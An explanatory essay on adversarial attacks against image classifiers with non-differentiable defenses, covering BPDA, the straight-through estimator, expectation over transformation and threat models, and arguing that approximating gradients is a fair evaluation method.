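# Whether Approximating Gradients Through Non-Differentiable Defenses Is a Fair Attack

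## Classifiers, gradients and threat models

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Changes to the pixels that no person would notice can make it return the wrong label. The network is differentiable, so attackers usually find such changes by using its gradient, which shows which way to adjust each pixel. Some defenses therefore put a non-differentiable step in front of the network, such as rounding the pixel values or compressing the picture as a JPEG. Attackers respond by running the real defense and using an approximate gradient for that step, most often with a technique called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

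The two sides disagree about what a successful attack of this kind proves. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) attributed the strength of their best defenses to their being random and non-differentiable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) concluded the opposite in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Whether an attack defeats a defense on its own terms depends on the threat model the defense was meant to withstand and on what a gradient does for an attacker.

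### Adversarial examples and their budget

Let *x* be an image with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a second image *x′* as an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong and D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where D measures distance and ε is a small limit called the perturbation budget. Some papers also require that the classifier got the original *x* right. Without the limit, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and call the new label an error.

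The most common distance is the maximum-change norm, written ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 under this norm lets an attacker change each value by at most 8. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every value in the picture may change at once. Papers often write this budget as 0.031. The main alternative is the Euclidean norm, ℓ₂, which limits the total size of the change and lets an attacker concentrate most of it in a few pixels.

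Neither norm matches human eyesight very well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which nobody would notice but which can produce a very large ℓ₂ distance. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are a narrow model of real threats, but keep using them because they are exact and because a system that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

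### Searching with the gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, *x*, *y*), which is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label *y*. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the image *x* to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, has one entry for every pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. For a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, the gradient has 120,000 entries. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network, computes them all in one backward pass. Estimating them by changing one value at a time would take 120,001 runs of the classifier, according to Mucsányi and colleagues.

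The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update, which for an image *xᵗ* at step *t* amounts to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x}L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, and α is the step size. The attack tries to increase the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. S is the set of permitted changes, and the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. Under the maximum-change norm, the projection clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. The attack also clips values below 0 or above 1. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 0.5/255, sixteen steps in one direction move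 a pixel from its original value to the limit.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This is evidence about ordinary networks, whose gradients an attacker can compute directly, and it does not apply to a defense that removes them.

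Defenses are usually judged by their robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, this would be measured against the worst attack the budget allows, but researchers usually can't compute that attack exactly, so a published figure covers only the attacks they tried. It is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, and a better attack may lower it. Later attacks don't always lower the figure. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for a network trained on adversarial examples of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% when they attacked that type of defense a year later.

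### Where the derivative goes missing

Call the classifier *f* and the defensive step in front of it *g*, so that the defended system computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). By the chain rule its gradient is a product:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here J_g is the table of derivatives of each output of *g* with respect to each of its inputs. If that table contains only zeros, the product is zero no matter how fragile *f* is. The sign of zero is zero, so *xᵗ⁺¹* equals *xᵗ* and PGD ends on the image it started from.

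Rounding has this effect. Its graph is a staircase, with a slope of zero on every step and no defined slope at the jumps. JPEG compression includes a rounding step. The encoder converts the colours to one brightness and two colour channels, subtracts 128, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8, and applies a discrete cosine transform, which re-expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. These operations are all smooth, but the encoder then divides each coefficient by an entry from a table and rounds to the nearest integer. The decoder multiplies by the same entry. With a table entry of 10, coefficients of 43 and 44 both become 4 and return as 40. Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked the gradient through standard JPEG numerically in *MetaCloak-JPEG*, a paper on altering photographs so that they resist use in deepfakes, and found that it was exactly zero at every pixel.

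Discrete encodings go further and replace the number with a code. Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, where position *k* out of *l* holds a one if the value exceeds *k*/*l*. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, and the code stays the same until the value passes 0.7. Image quilting, from Guo and colleagues, rebuilds the picture out of small patches from clean images, choosing patches that closely resemble the parts they replace. A slight change to the input normally doesn't change which patches are chosen.

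None of this makes the defended classifier constant. A derivative describes infinitesimally small changes, but a budget of 8/255 allows larger ones. Guo and colleagues also tested a defense that reduces each colour value to 3 bits. If it sorts the 256 possible values into eight equal bins of 32, a value within 8 of a boundary can cross it. Away from the two ends of the scale, an attacker can therefore change the network's input at half of all values, even though the derivative is zero throughout. The attacker still lacks an efficient way to know which crossings do damage.

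*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) explains that people who train networks with rounded internal values run into the same flat functions. The attackers took their simplest workaround from research on training these networks.

### What a threat model fixes

A threat model is the statement of conditions under which a defense claims to hold. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense itself, since without one nobody can say which experiment would refute the claim. Combining their account with the checklist of Athalye and colleagues, a full statement settles

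- what counts as success, any wrong label or one that the attacker chose in advance;
- which changes to the image are permitted, meaning the norm and the budget;
- whether the attacker knows the classifier's architecture, its weights, and the algorithm and data that trained it;
- whether the attacker knows that there is a defense, how it works and with what parameters;
- for a randomized defense, whether the attacker knows the random values drawn at test time or only their distribution;
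- whether the attacker may submit images to the system, and whether full scores come back or only the top label.

The list does not include the attacker's search method. This omission is important for BPDA, which changes how an attacker searches for an adversarial example but not which images are permitted. However, the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) says that "fair attackers" must follow a defense's threat model exactly, and its example threat model specifies the kind of attack, "gradient and approximation-based", as well as an ℓ₂ limit of 1.5. Sources also disagree about computing power. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap it artificially, for instance at a few thousand attack steps, whereas *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort among the things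 that define an attacker.

There is little dispute about the basic rule. Carlini and colleagues, who include several well-known attackers, write that attack papers should always test a defense under its stated threat model. If a defense is claimed to be robust up to an ℓ₂ distance of 1.5, an adversarial example under another norm may be worth publishing, but it does not break the defense.

In a white-box threat model, the attacker knows the classifier and the defense in full. Athalye and colleagues exclude only the random numbers drawn at test time, for which the attacker knows the distribution but not the values. The assumption of full knowledge comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle is that designers should expect the enemy to know the mechanism and should keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the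 system's internals and typically can only send inputs and observe outputs.

Researchers define "gray-box" differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses it for everything between white-box and black-box. Guo and colleagues used it for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but doesn't know that any defense exists, and *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses it the same way. Meng and Chen (2017) used it for a much better-informed attacker in *MagNet*, which presents a defense that passes images through a second network to clean them.

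| Source | Label | Knowledge of the classifier | Knowledge of the defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues | gray-box | architecture and weights | none, not even that it exists |
| Meng and Chen | black-box | everything | not its parameters |
| Meng and Chen | gray-box | everything | everything except its parameters |
| NIST | gray-box | partial, for example architecture without weights | not specified |

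*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attacker who knows as little about the defense as the one in Guo and colleagues' gray-box setting, but calls the setting "oblivious" or black-box. So the 60% of gray-box attacks that Guo and colleagues report eliminating and Meng and Chen's 80% gray-box accuracy were measured against different kinds of attackers.

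Guo and colleagues also make a claim that goes beyond this experimental setting. In defining the problem, they write that a complex, non-differentiable and perhaps random transformation makes an attack difficult even for someone who knows both the classifier and the transformation. An attack that exploits knowledge of the defense bears on that broader claim, but it doesn't change the gray-box measurements, which were taken against an attacker who didn't know about the defense.

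### Three ways to obscure a gradient

Researchers had long used "gradient masking" for any defense that leaves an attacker without useful gradients, including networks that had learned to have misleading ones. Athalye and colleagues coined "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defense's design causes the problem, and sorted these cases into three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect gradients. Thermometer encoding, JPEG compression and rounding cause them, and numerical instability can cause them unintentionally.

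Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One defense that Athalye and colleagues studied enlarges a 299×299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attacker who differentiates through one random combination gets a correct gradient for that combination. But the classifier picks a new one when it processes the finished image, and a perturbation tuned to one combination may not work for another.

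Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. The chain rule then multiplies one factor per round. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000, so a gradient that exists mathematically is useless in practice. PixelDefend is the standard example. It uses a generative model (a network trained to judge how probable an image is) to move each input towards a more probable image nearby. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack through the whole system partly for this reason and partly because of the computation required. Diffusion-based purification, a later related defense, adds noise to an image and removes it over many steps, which combines a similarly long chain with fresh randomness.

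## How an attacker approximates a missing gradient

In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), Bengio, Léonard and Courville compared four ways of estimating a gradient through neurons that output only 0 or 1. Like rounding, these neurons have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The crudest method, which they called the straight-through estimator, uses the gradient with respect to a neuron's output, unchanged, as the gradient with respect to its input. This estimate is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of such neurons, but they could not guarantee the sign through more layers.

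### The straight-through estimator

Athalye and colleagues applied the same idea to images. Many defenses clean or simplify a picture while leaving it looking much the same, so that *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. If *g* barely changes its input, then its derivative ought to resemble that of the identity function, which is 1. Putting the identity in place of J_g in the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

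The attacker runs the real defense on the current image, computes the undefended classifier's gradient at the defended image, and uses that gradient to update the current image. The attacker then repeats these steps with the updated image.

This takes one line of code. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the defended image as

$$g(x) = x + \mathrm{sg}\left[g(x) - x\right]$$

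where sg, for "stop-gradient", instructs the software to treat whatever is in the brackets as a constant. The value is exactly *g*(*x*), but the derivative is 1. The method is still in use: *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a defense that purifies images before classification, runs its white-box test with the identity version.

In a small example, a picture has two pixels, and the defense rounds each to the nearest quarter, *q*(*x*) = round(4*x*)/4. The classifier computes the score *q*(*x*₁) − *q*(*x*₂) and labels the image A if the score is above 0. For the image (0.66, 0.40), 4 × 0.66 = 2.64 rounds to 3 and 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 rounds to 2, so the defended image is (0.75, 0.50), the score is 0.25 and the label is A. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05 and wants to lower the score to 0.

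The true gradient is zero, because a tiny change to 0.66 or 0.40 doesn't change what either value rounds to. The straight-through gradient is the gradient of *z*₁ − *z*₂ at (0.75, 0.50), which is (1, −1). To lower the score, the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second, each by the full 0.05, and arrives at (0.61, 0.45). Since 4 × 0.61 = 2.44 and 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 both round to 2, both pixels become 0.50, the score is 0, and the label is no longer A.

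Only the first pixel contributed, by crossing the rounding boundary at 0.625. The estimator supplies a direction but no information about where that boundary is, and the step happened to be long enough to cross it. Smaller steps would also have worked. With a step size of 0.01, the score stays at 0.25 for the first three steps, and the fourth takes the pixel across the boundary to 0.62. An attacker using the true gradient would have no reason to take even the first of those steps, because that gradient is zero.

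### Choosing a better stand-in

Suppose now that the defense also inverts the picture, so that each pixel becomes 1 − *q*(*x*), and that the classifier was trained on inverted pictures and so computes *z*₂ − *z*₁. The whole system gives every image the same score as before. For example, the image (0.66, 0.40) becomes (0.25, 0.50), which again scores 0.25. But the classifier's own gradient is now (−1, 1), so an attacker who passes it straight through the defense raises the first pixel and lowers the second. The new image is (0.71, 0.35), which the defense turns into (0.25, 0.75). The score rises to 0.50, so the attack has made the classifier more confident in the right answer.

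The function 1 − *x* is a better stand-in for this defense. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so the chain rule flips both signs and gives (1, −1). The step again goes to (0.61, 0.45), and the score falls to 0. An attacker who tried only the identity might have thought the inversion gave some protection, although the same adversarial example breaks both versions.

This is the general form of BPDA. The attacker picks a differentiable function *s* that resembles the defense and computes

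$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

When *s*(*x*) = *x*, this is the straight-through estimator. The stand-in can replace the whole defense or a single layer deep inside a network. It can also replace a component that is differentiable but has a useless gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did with PixelDefend's long chain of updates. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a software wrapper that makes the substitution easy. It takes a defense and a second function, and uses the second only to compute derivatives.

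An attacker also has to decide how much of a defense to approximate. Fardin and colleagues used the straight-through estimator only for JPEG's rounding step and differentiated everything else exactly, which gave them a non-zero gradient at every pixel at the three quality settings they checked. For the basic codec, this gives the same gradient as using the identity for the whole of JPEG, because the decoder's linear operations undo the encoder's and the estimator treats rounding as having a slope of 1. The two approaches differ only where the codec does something the decoder can't undo, such as clipping values that fall outside the permitted range.

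### Why the real defense stays in the forward pass

Athalye and colleagues tried the simpler method of replacing *g* with *s* everywhere and attacking the resulting differentiable network. They found that this made the attack on PixelDefend completely ineffective and the attack on thermometer encoding many times weaker.

If *s* is the identity, replacing *g* everywhere means attacking the classifier as though there were no defense. In the two-pixel example, this attacker calculates a score of *x*₁ − *x*₂, which starts at 0.26 and is still 0.16 after the step to (0.61, 0.45). The attack appears to have failed, although the real score is 0. A nonlinear classifier creates another problem, because the attacker computes the gradient at a picture that the classifier will never receive.

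Xu and colleagues presented their experiment as a test of the straight-through estimator, but it isolates the effect of the forward pass. As the defense, they printed six images on an office laser printer, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the cropped photos to a classifier, which got five right. An ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 fooled the classifier on all six digital files, but the classifier got three right after they were printed and photographed. Xu and colleagues then repeated the attack, printing and photographing the image at every step and using the identity for the backward pass. The classifier got none of these photos right, though it got three of the digital files right because the attack had optimized the images for the printer and camera. Both attacks treat the derivative of printing as the identity, so they differ only in whether the forward pass includes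 the printer and camera. Six images is a very small sample, but a much larger comparison in *Keep It Real*, by Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), found a similar effect. With JPEG as the defense and a budget of 4/255, an attack on the classifier alone left ImageNet accuracy at 66%. Running the real JPEG codec in the forward pass, again with the identity backward, reduced it to 19%.

### Thermometer encoding

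The ten-level thermometer code for a pixel value of 0.66 is 1111110000. The identity can't stand in for this step, since one number goes in and ten come out. Athalye and colleagues used

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - \tfrac{k}{l},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

for position *k* out of *l*. For 0.66 the ten values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros.

Their paper states that applying "floor", which rounds down, to these values gives back the encoding. It doesn't. Rounding them down gives ten zeros, and so does rounding down for any other pixel value, because *x* − *k*/*l* is always below 1 when *x* is at most 1 and *k* is at least 1. The operation has to be "ceiling", which rounds up:

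$$\tau(x)_k = \left\lceil \hat{\tau}(x)_k \right\rceil$$

This gives 1111110000, as it should. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) use the ceiling in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. (They also define the encoding with "greater than or equal to", which makes the ceiling wrong for a pixel exactly on a threshold. With the strict inequality in the 2018 paper, the ceiling is right for every pixel.) The slip doesn't affect the attack, which runs the real encoding forward and takes only the derivative from the stand-in.

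That derivative is simple. The cap at 1 never takes effect, so the slope of position *k* is 1 if the pixel exceeds *k*/*l* and 0 if it is below. For 0.66 the slopes are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}\Bigg|_{\tau = 1111110000}$$

The attacker adds up the network's derivatives at the positions that currently hold a one. This is a rough approximation because it leaves out position 7, which would switch on if the pixel rose past 0.7, and counts the first five positions in full, though no small change could switch them off. With a budget of 0.031, this pixel can only move between 0.629 and 0.691, so its code can't change at all. About six in ten pixel values lie close enough to a threshold to cross it, and the attack has to rely on pixels with those values.

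The stand-in isn't numerically close to the encoding either. At position 6 it gives 0.06 where the code has a 1. Athalye and colleagues describe BPDA as working when the two functions are similar, but these two are similar mainly in direction, in that no entry of either one falls when the pixel value rises. That was enough for their attack to defeat the encoding. The numerical mismatch probably explains why using the stand-in in both passes did so badly here, since a network trained on ones and zeros would then receive inputs like 0.56 and 0.46.

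### Differentiable JPEG

A stand-in can also be good enough for both passes. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, rebuilt the codec from differentiable operations. The colour conversion and the cosine transform are matrix multiplications, and the shrinking of the two colour channels is an average over squares of 2 by 2 pixels. That leaves the rounding. Writing ⌊*u*⌉ for the integer nearest to *u*, they replaced it with

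$$r(u) = \lfloor u \rceil + \left(u - \lfloor u \rceil\right)^3$$

A value of 4.3 becomes 4.027 instead of 4. The error is largest, at 0.125, halfway between two integers. The slope is 3(*u* − ⌊*u*⌉)², which is 0.27 at 4.3, reaches 0.75 at the halfway points and averages 0.25.

The uneven slope helps an attacker because it steers the attack away from details that compression would erase. A fine-grained wave pattern with a coefficient of 5 and a table entry of 100 becomes 0.05 after division, so JPEG will delete it, and the slope there is only 0.0075. A coarser pattern with a coefficient of 43 and an entry of 10 becomes 4.3 and gets a slope of 0.27. The identity gives both patterns a slope of 1, so it doesn't favor the one more likely to survive.

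Shin and Song tested the finished images on a real JPEG codec, using the first 1,000 images of an ImageNet validation set. At the low quality setting of 25, the classifier got 60.2% right with no attack. A ten-step attack with a budget of 1/255 that ignored JPEG reduced this to 52.0%, and one that used the approximation reduced it to 12.9%. But the images made with the approximation were too specialized to JPEG, and the classifier got 62.2% of them right when they weren't compressed. Shin and Song then combined the gradients of four versions of the system, one without JPEG and three at different quality settings, and gave more weight to the versions that the attack was fooling least. At a budget of 3/255, this left accuracy at 10.6% or lower on all four.

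*Differentiable JPEG* (2024) lists steps that earlier approximations of JPEG left out, including clipping the pixel values and rounding the entries of the quantization table. It adds smooth versions of these steps. The resulting approximation was closer to a real codec's output than the best earlier one by an average of 3.47 decibels, on a logarithmic scale of image error. The improvement was largest at strong compression, where it reached 9.51 decibels.

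### Networks that imitate the defense

Working out a formula by hand is hard for a complicated defense, so an attacker can train a network to do the imitating. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, give the objective for a transformation *t* with random settings θ:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left\| \tilde{t}_{\phi}(x_i; \theta) - t(x_i; \theta) \right\|_2$$

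The attacker runs the defense on many images, trains a network *t̃* with weights φ to reproduce the outputs, and then uses the network's derivative in the backward pass. The attacker must be able to run the defense but does not need to differentiate it or read its code.

This objective rewards the network for matching outputs, but the attacker needs useful gradients. A network that reproduced the rounding function perfectly would also reproduce its zero gradient and be useless to the attacker. The method therefore depends on the network being a smooth, slightly inaccurate copy, and the objective does not ensure that the network's gradients are sensible where its outputs are nearly right.

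Sitawarin and colleagues studied a defense that applies several random transformations in a row. They trained a small six-layer network to imitate each transformation, but these networks were worse substitutes than the identity function. The researchers suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels up to 11 places away, whereas cropping and enlarging a picture 224 pixels wide moves its contents much further. The training may have settled on a poor solution. The networks also learned from untouched images but received partly transformed ones during the attack. Because the attacker multiplies the derivatives of several networks together, one inaccurate network can make the combined gradient inaccurate.

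Räber and colleagues got better results with a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several scales, so it can take in much larger regions. They attacked JPEG and several neural-network compression systems. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that a standard classifier still got right after ten PGD steps with a budget of 4/255, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Defense | Attack ignores the defense | Real defense forward, identity backward | Real defense forward, U-Net backward | Gradient through the codec |
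| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | 65.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 (with Shin and Song's approximation) |
| Hyperprior | 48.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| HiFiC | 59.5 | 44.7 | 24.0 | 11.8 |
| CRDR, high realism | 59.8 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 35.9 |

The U-Net beat the identity on all four. Hyperprior is a neural codec trained to keep its output close to the original, and replacing its own gradient with random noise made almost no difference to the attack. HiFiC and CRDR are designed to produce realistic pictures, and they add plausible detail, such as leaf texture, that the compressed data no longer contains. Their own gradients work, and work better than either the identity or the U-Net. This is probably because the added detail doesn't follow the input pixel by pixel, so neither the identity nor a smooth copy of the codec approximates the gradient well.

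An attacker can also train a differentiable substitute that imitates the classifier and the defense together. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) did this for a classifier defended by thermometer encoding, then used the substitute models to craft adversarial examples.

### Averaging over random draws

Against a defense with random settings *r*, the sensible target is the average loss over all draws. For a differentiable transformation, the gradient of that average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample of *k* draws:

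$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[L(f(g_r(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(g_{r_j}(x)), y)$$

This is expectation over transformation (EOT). Wiyatno and colleagues recount that it began as a way to make adversarial objects, including 3D-printed ones, that survive rotation, rescaling and changes of viewpoint. The attacker makes new random draws at every step. Athalye and colleagues found ten draws per step sufficient against a defense that randomly switches off neurons. The inventors of the random resizing defense had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and Athalye and colleagues found that the attack overfitted to that set. *PurSAMERE* avoids this problem by fixing the random seed, which makes the defense deterministic, and giving the seed to the attacker.

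EOT alone doesn't work against a defense that is both random and flat, such as image quilting, because the average of many zero gradients is zero. The attacker instead applies BPDA within each random draw and averages the resulting gradients. If the identity function stands in for the defense, the attacker averages the classifier's gradient over *k* differently defended versions of the image.

Randomness also helps explain why the straight-through estimator works. If the defense that rounds to the nearest quarter first adds a random amount between −0.125 and 0.125 to each pixel, the function is still a staircase for any single draw. But a pixel of 0.66 now becomes 0.75 with probability 0.64 and 0.50 with probability 0.36, which averages to 0.66. The average output equals the input for every other value too, so the slope of the average is exactly 1, which is the slope the straight-through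 estimator uses. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) generalizes this point. It treats the identity as the simplest case of a surrogate gradient and shows that a surrogate gradient can approximate the true gradient of a noisy version of the network, where the choice of surrogate determines the noise.

On this reading, the estimator describes how the defended value changes on average across a whole rounding step. In the example, that step extends 0.125 to either side, while the attacker may move the input by only 0.05.

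### Reparameterization

Sometimes the attacker can do without the defense's gradient altogether. Suppose there is a differentiable function *h* whose outputs the defense leaves unchanged, so that *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*) for every *z*. If the attacker writes the image as *x* = *h*(*z*) and searches over *z*, then

$$L(f(g(h(z))), y) = L(f(h(z)), y)$$

and *g* has disappeared from the calculation. The budget still applies to the image *h*(*z*), so the attacker has to find a *z* whose image is close to the original.

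Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which protects a classifier of handwritten digits. The defense has a generator *G*, a network that turns a list of numbers *z* into a picture of a digit. It searches by gradient descent for the *z* whose picture is closest to the input, and classifies that picture instead. Differentiating through the search is hopeless, but a picture that the generator produced is already its own closest match. So the attackers minimized

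$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong and *c* sets the balance between the two aims. The gradient passes through the generator only once. The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the classifier without a defense.

Those successes assumed a perfect search. The search in the actual Defense-GAN moves even a generated picture to a slightly different one, which ruined the adversarial examples, so the attackers used BPDA instead. Reparameterization also needs images near the original that the defense leaves unchanged. Rounding to the nearest quarter leaves only 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 unchanged, and none of these is within 0.05 of 0.66.

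### When the approximation should work

PGD under the maximum-change norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a substitute gradient with the right signs gives the same step as the true gradient, even if its magnitudes are badly wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that the straight-through gradient always has the right sign, because brightening a pixel in the file brightens the matching pixel in the photo, and that it is therefore the best choice for attacks that use only signs. The argument holds if each output pixel depends only on the matching input pixel and increases with it. The inverting defense breaks that condition, and so, less obviously, does anything that mixes neighbouring pixels. After a blur, the effect of one input pixel is a weighted sum of several entries of the classifier's gradient, and this sum can have the opposite sign to the entry at the pixel's own position.

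If the defense shifts the picture sideways by one pixel, using the identity as the stand-in assigns every gradient entry to the wrong pixel. Xu and colleagues name imperfect cropping of their photos as one likely reason their physical attack remained much weaker than a digital one. An attacker who knows the shift can include it in the stand-in, because moving pixels is differentiable.

Errors also accumulate when an attack uses several stand-ins in sequence. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues could guarantee that their estimated gradient had the right sign through one layer, but not through several. An attacker therefore does better to use exact derivatives wherever they exist and are usable, and to approximate only the rest.

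Attackers can check some of this as they go. Because the real defense runs at every step, they can see whether the loss moves in the direction the gradient predicted. In the inverting example, the score rose when it should have fallen, a clear sign of a bad stand-in. A score that doesn't move is harder to interpret. If the budget in the two-pixel example is reduced from 0.05 to 0.03, the first pixel can get no lower than 0.63, which still rounds to 0.75, and the second can get no higher than 0.43, which still rounds to 0.50. The straight-through attack then leaves the score at 0.25, the lowest score of any permitted image. With a real image and a real classifier, the attacker would see the same unchanged score if an adversarial example existed but the stand-in was too poor for the attack to find it.

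## The case that the attack is fair

Athalye, Carlini, Wagner and other researchers who attack published defenses treat BPDA as being as fair as PGD. In their view, a threat model limits what the attacker knows and can access and which images the attacker may submit, but not how the attacker finds them. Carlini and colleagues write that the threat model "must not constrain the approach an attacker takes". BPDA stays within the permitted perturbation budget and uses only knowledge that a white-box attacker already has.

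### What it takes to refute a claim

Calling a defended classifier robust on an image means claiming that no adversarial example exists within the budget, so an attacker refutes the claim by producing one. Anyone can check the example by measuring its distance from the original image and running the real defense and classifier on it once, and neither check uses a gradient. In the two-pixel example, the image (0.61, 0.45) refutes the claim about (0.66, 0.40) whether the attacker found it with a straight-through gradient or by guessing.

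An inaccurate gradient can therefore only weaken the attack. If it sends the search in the wrong direction and adversarial examples are missed, the published robust accuracy is too high. The inaccuracy can't make that figure too low, because every success is an image that the unmodified defense got wrong.

Defenses are usually published with a percentage for accuracy under attack, so one adversarial example doesn't refute the claim. If a defense claims 80% on 10,000 test images, an attacker has to cause more than 2,000 errors. The attacker needs only one method that does this, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed, as Athalye and colleagues point out.

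Randomized defenses are an exception to the rule that an attack's success can't be false. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits that draws random numbers internally, and found that it mislabeled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same image 60 times gives a 95% chance of at least one error. Running the classifier repeatedly on each finished image guards against this. For two randomized defenses, Athalye and colleagues also reported results that counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. With a 10% error rate, that would happen by chance once in ten billion attempts.

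### Writing the attack into the threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, the survey that includes the type of attack in its example of a threat model, bases its advice on the guide by Carlini and colleagues, whose own example doesn't mention a type of attack. (The survey's version permits "approximation-based" attacks, which on a natural reading include BPDA.)

The addition matters because a claim about named attacks is easy to satisfy. Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that for any attack, somebody can build a defense that stops it and still isn't robust. For example, somebody could take an undefended network and add a layer that rounds its final scores extremely finely. The rounding makes every gradient zero, so PGD fails on every image. But the labels don't change, except perhaps where two scores almost tie, so nearly all of the old adversarial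 examples still work. An attacker who knows about the layer can delete it from a private copy of the network, attack the copy, and submit the resulting images to the real system.

One published defense accidentally contained something similar. It combined many classifiers using error-correcting codes, and its implementation took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically this returns the original number, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the steps that interfered with the gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy from a reported 57% to 5% with perturbations limited to 0.031.

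Carlini and colleagues conclude more generally that masking can make a gradient search fail without shrinking the set of adversarial examples. Some non-differentiable defenses do more than the extra rounding layer does. JPEG compression, for example, deletes some fine patterns that an attacker might have used. Such a defense may remove some adversarial examples and hide others, and if an attack fails because it has no gradient to follow, the failure doesn't show which examples were removed and which were only hidden.

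### Limits on computation

Athalye and colleagues reject the possible objection that BPDA's extra steps take too much computation. They argue that a defense isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers would have enough computing power for 100 steps but not for 1,000.

The number of attack steps can greatly change the published accuracy. One defense trained several networks together and encouraged them to make different predictions. Its original evaluation used ten-step attacks and found 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by making the steps three times longer, to 10% by also using 250 steps, and to 7% by also repeating the attack three times on each image. A different attack on the remaining images brought accuracy to 0%. The networks were the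 same throughout, so the 48% reflected where the first attack had stopped.

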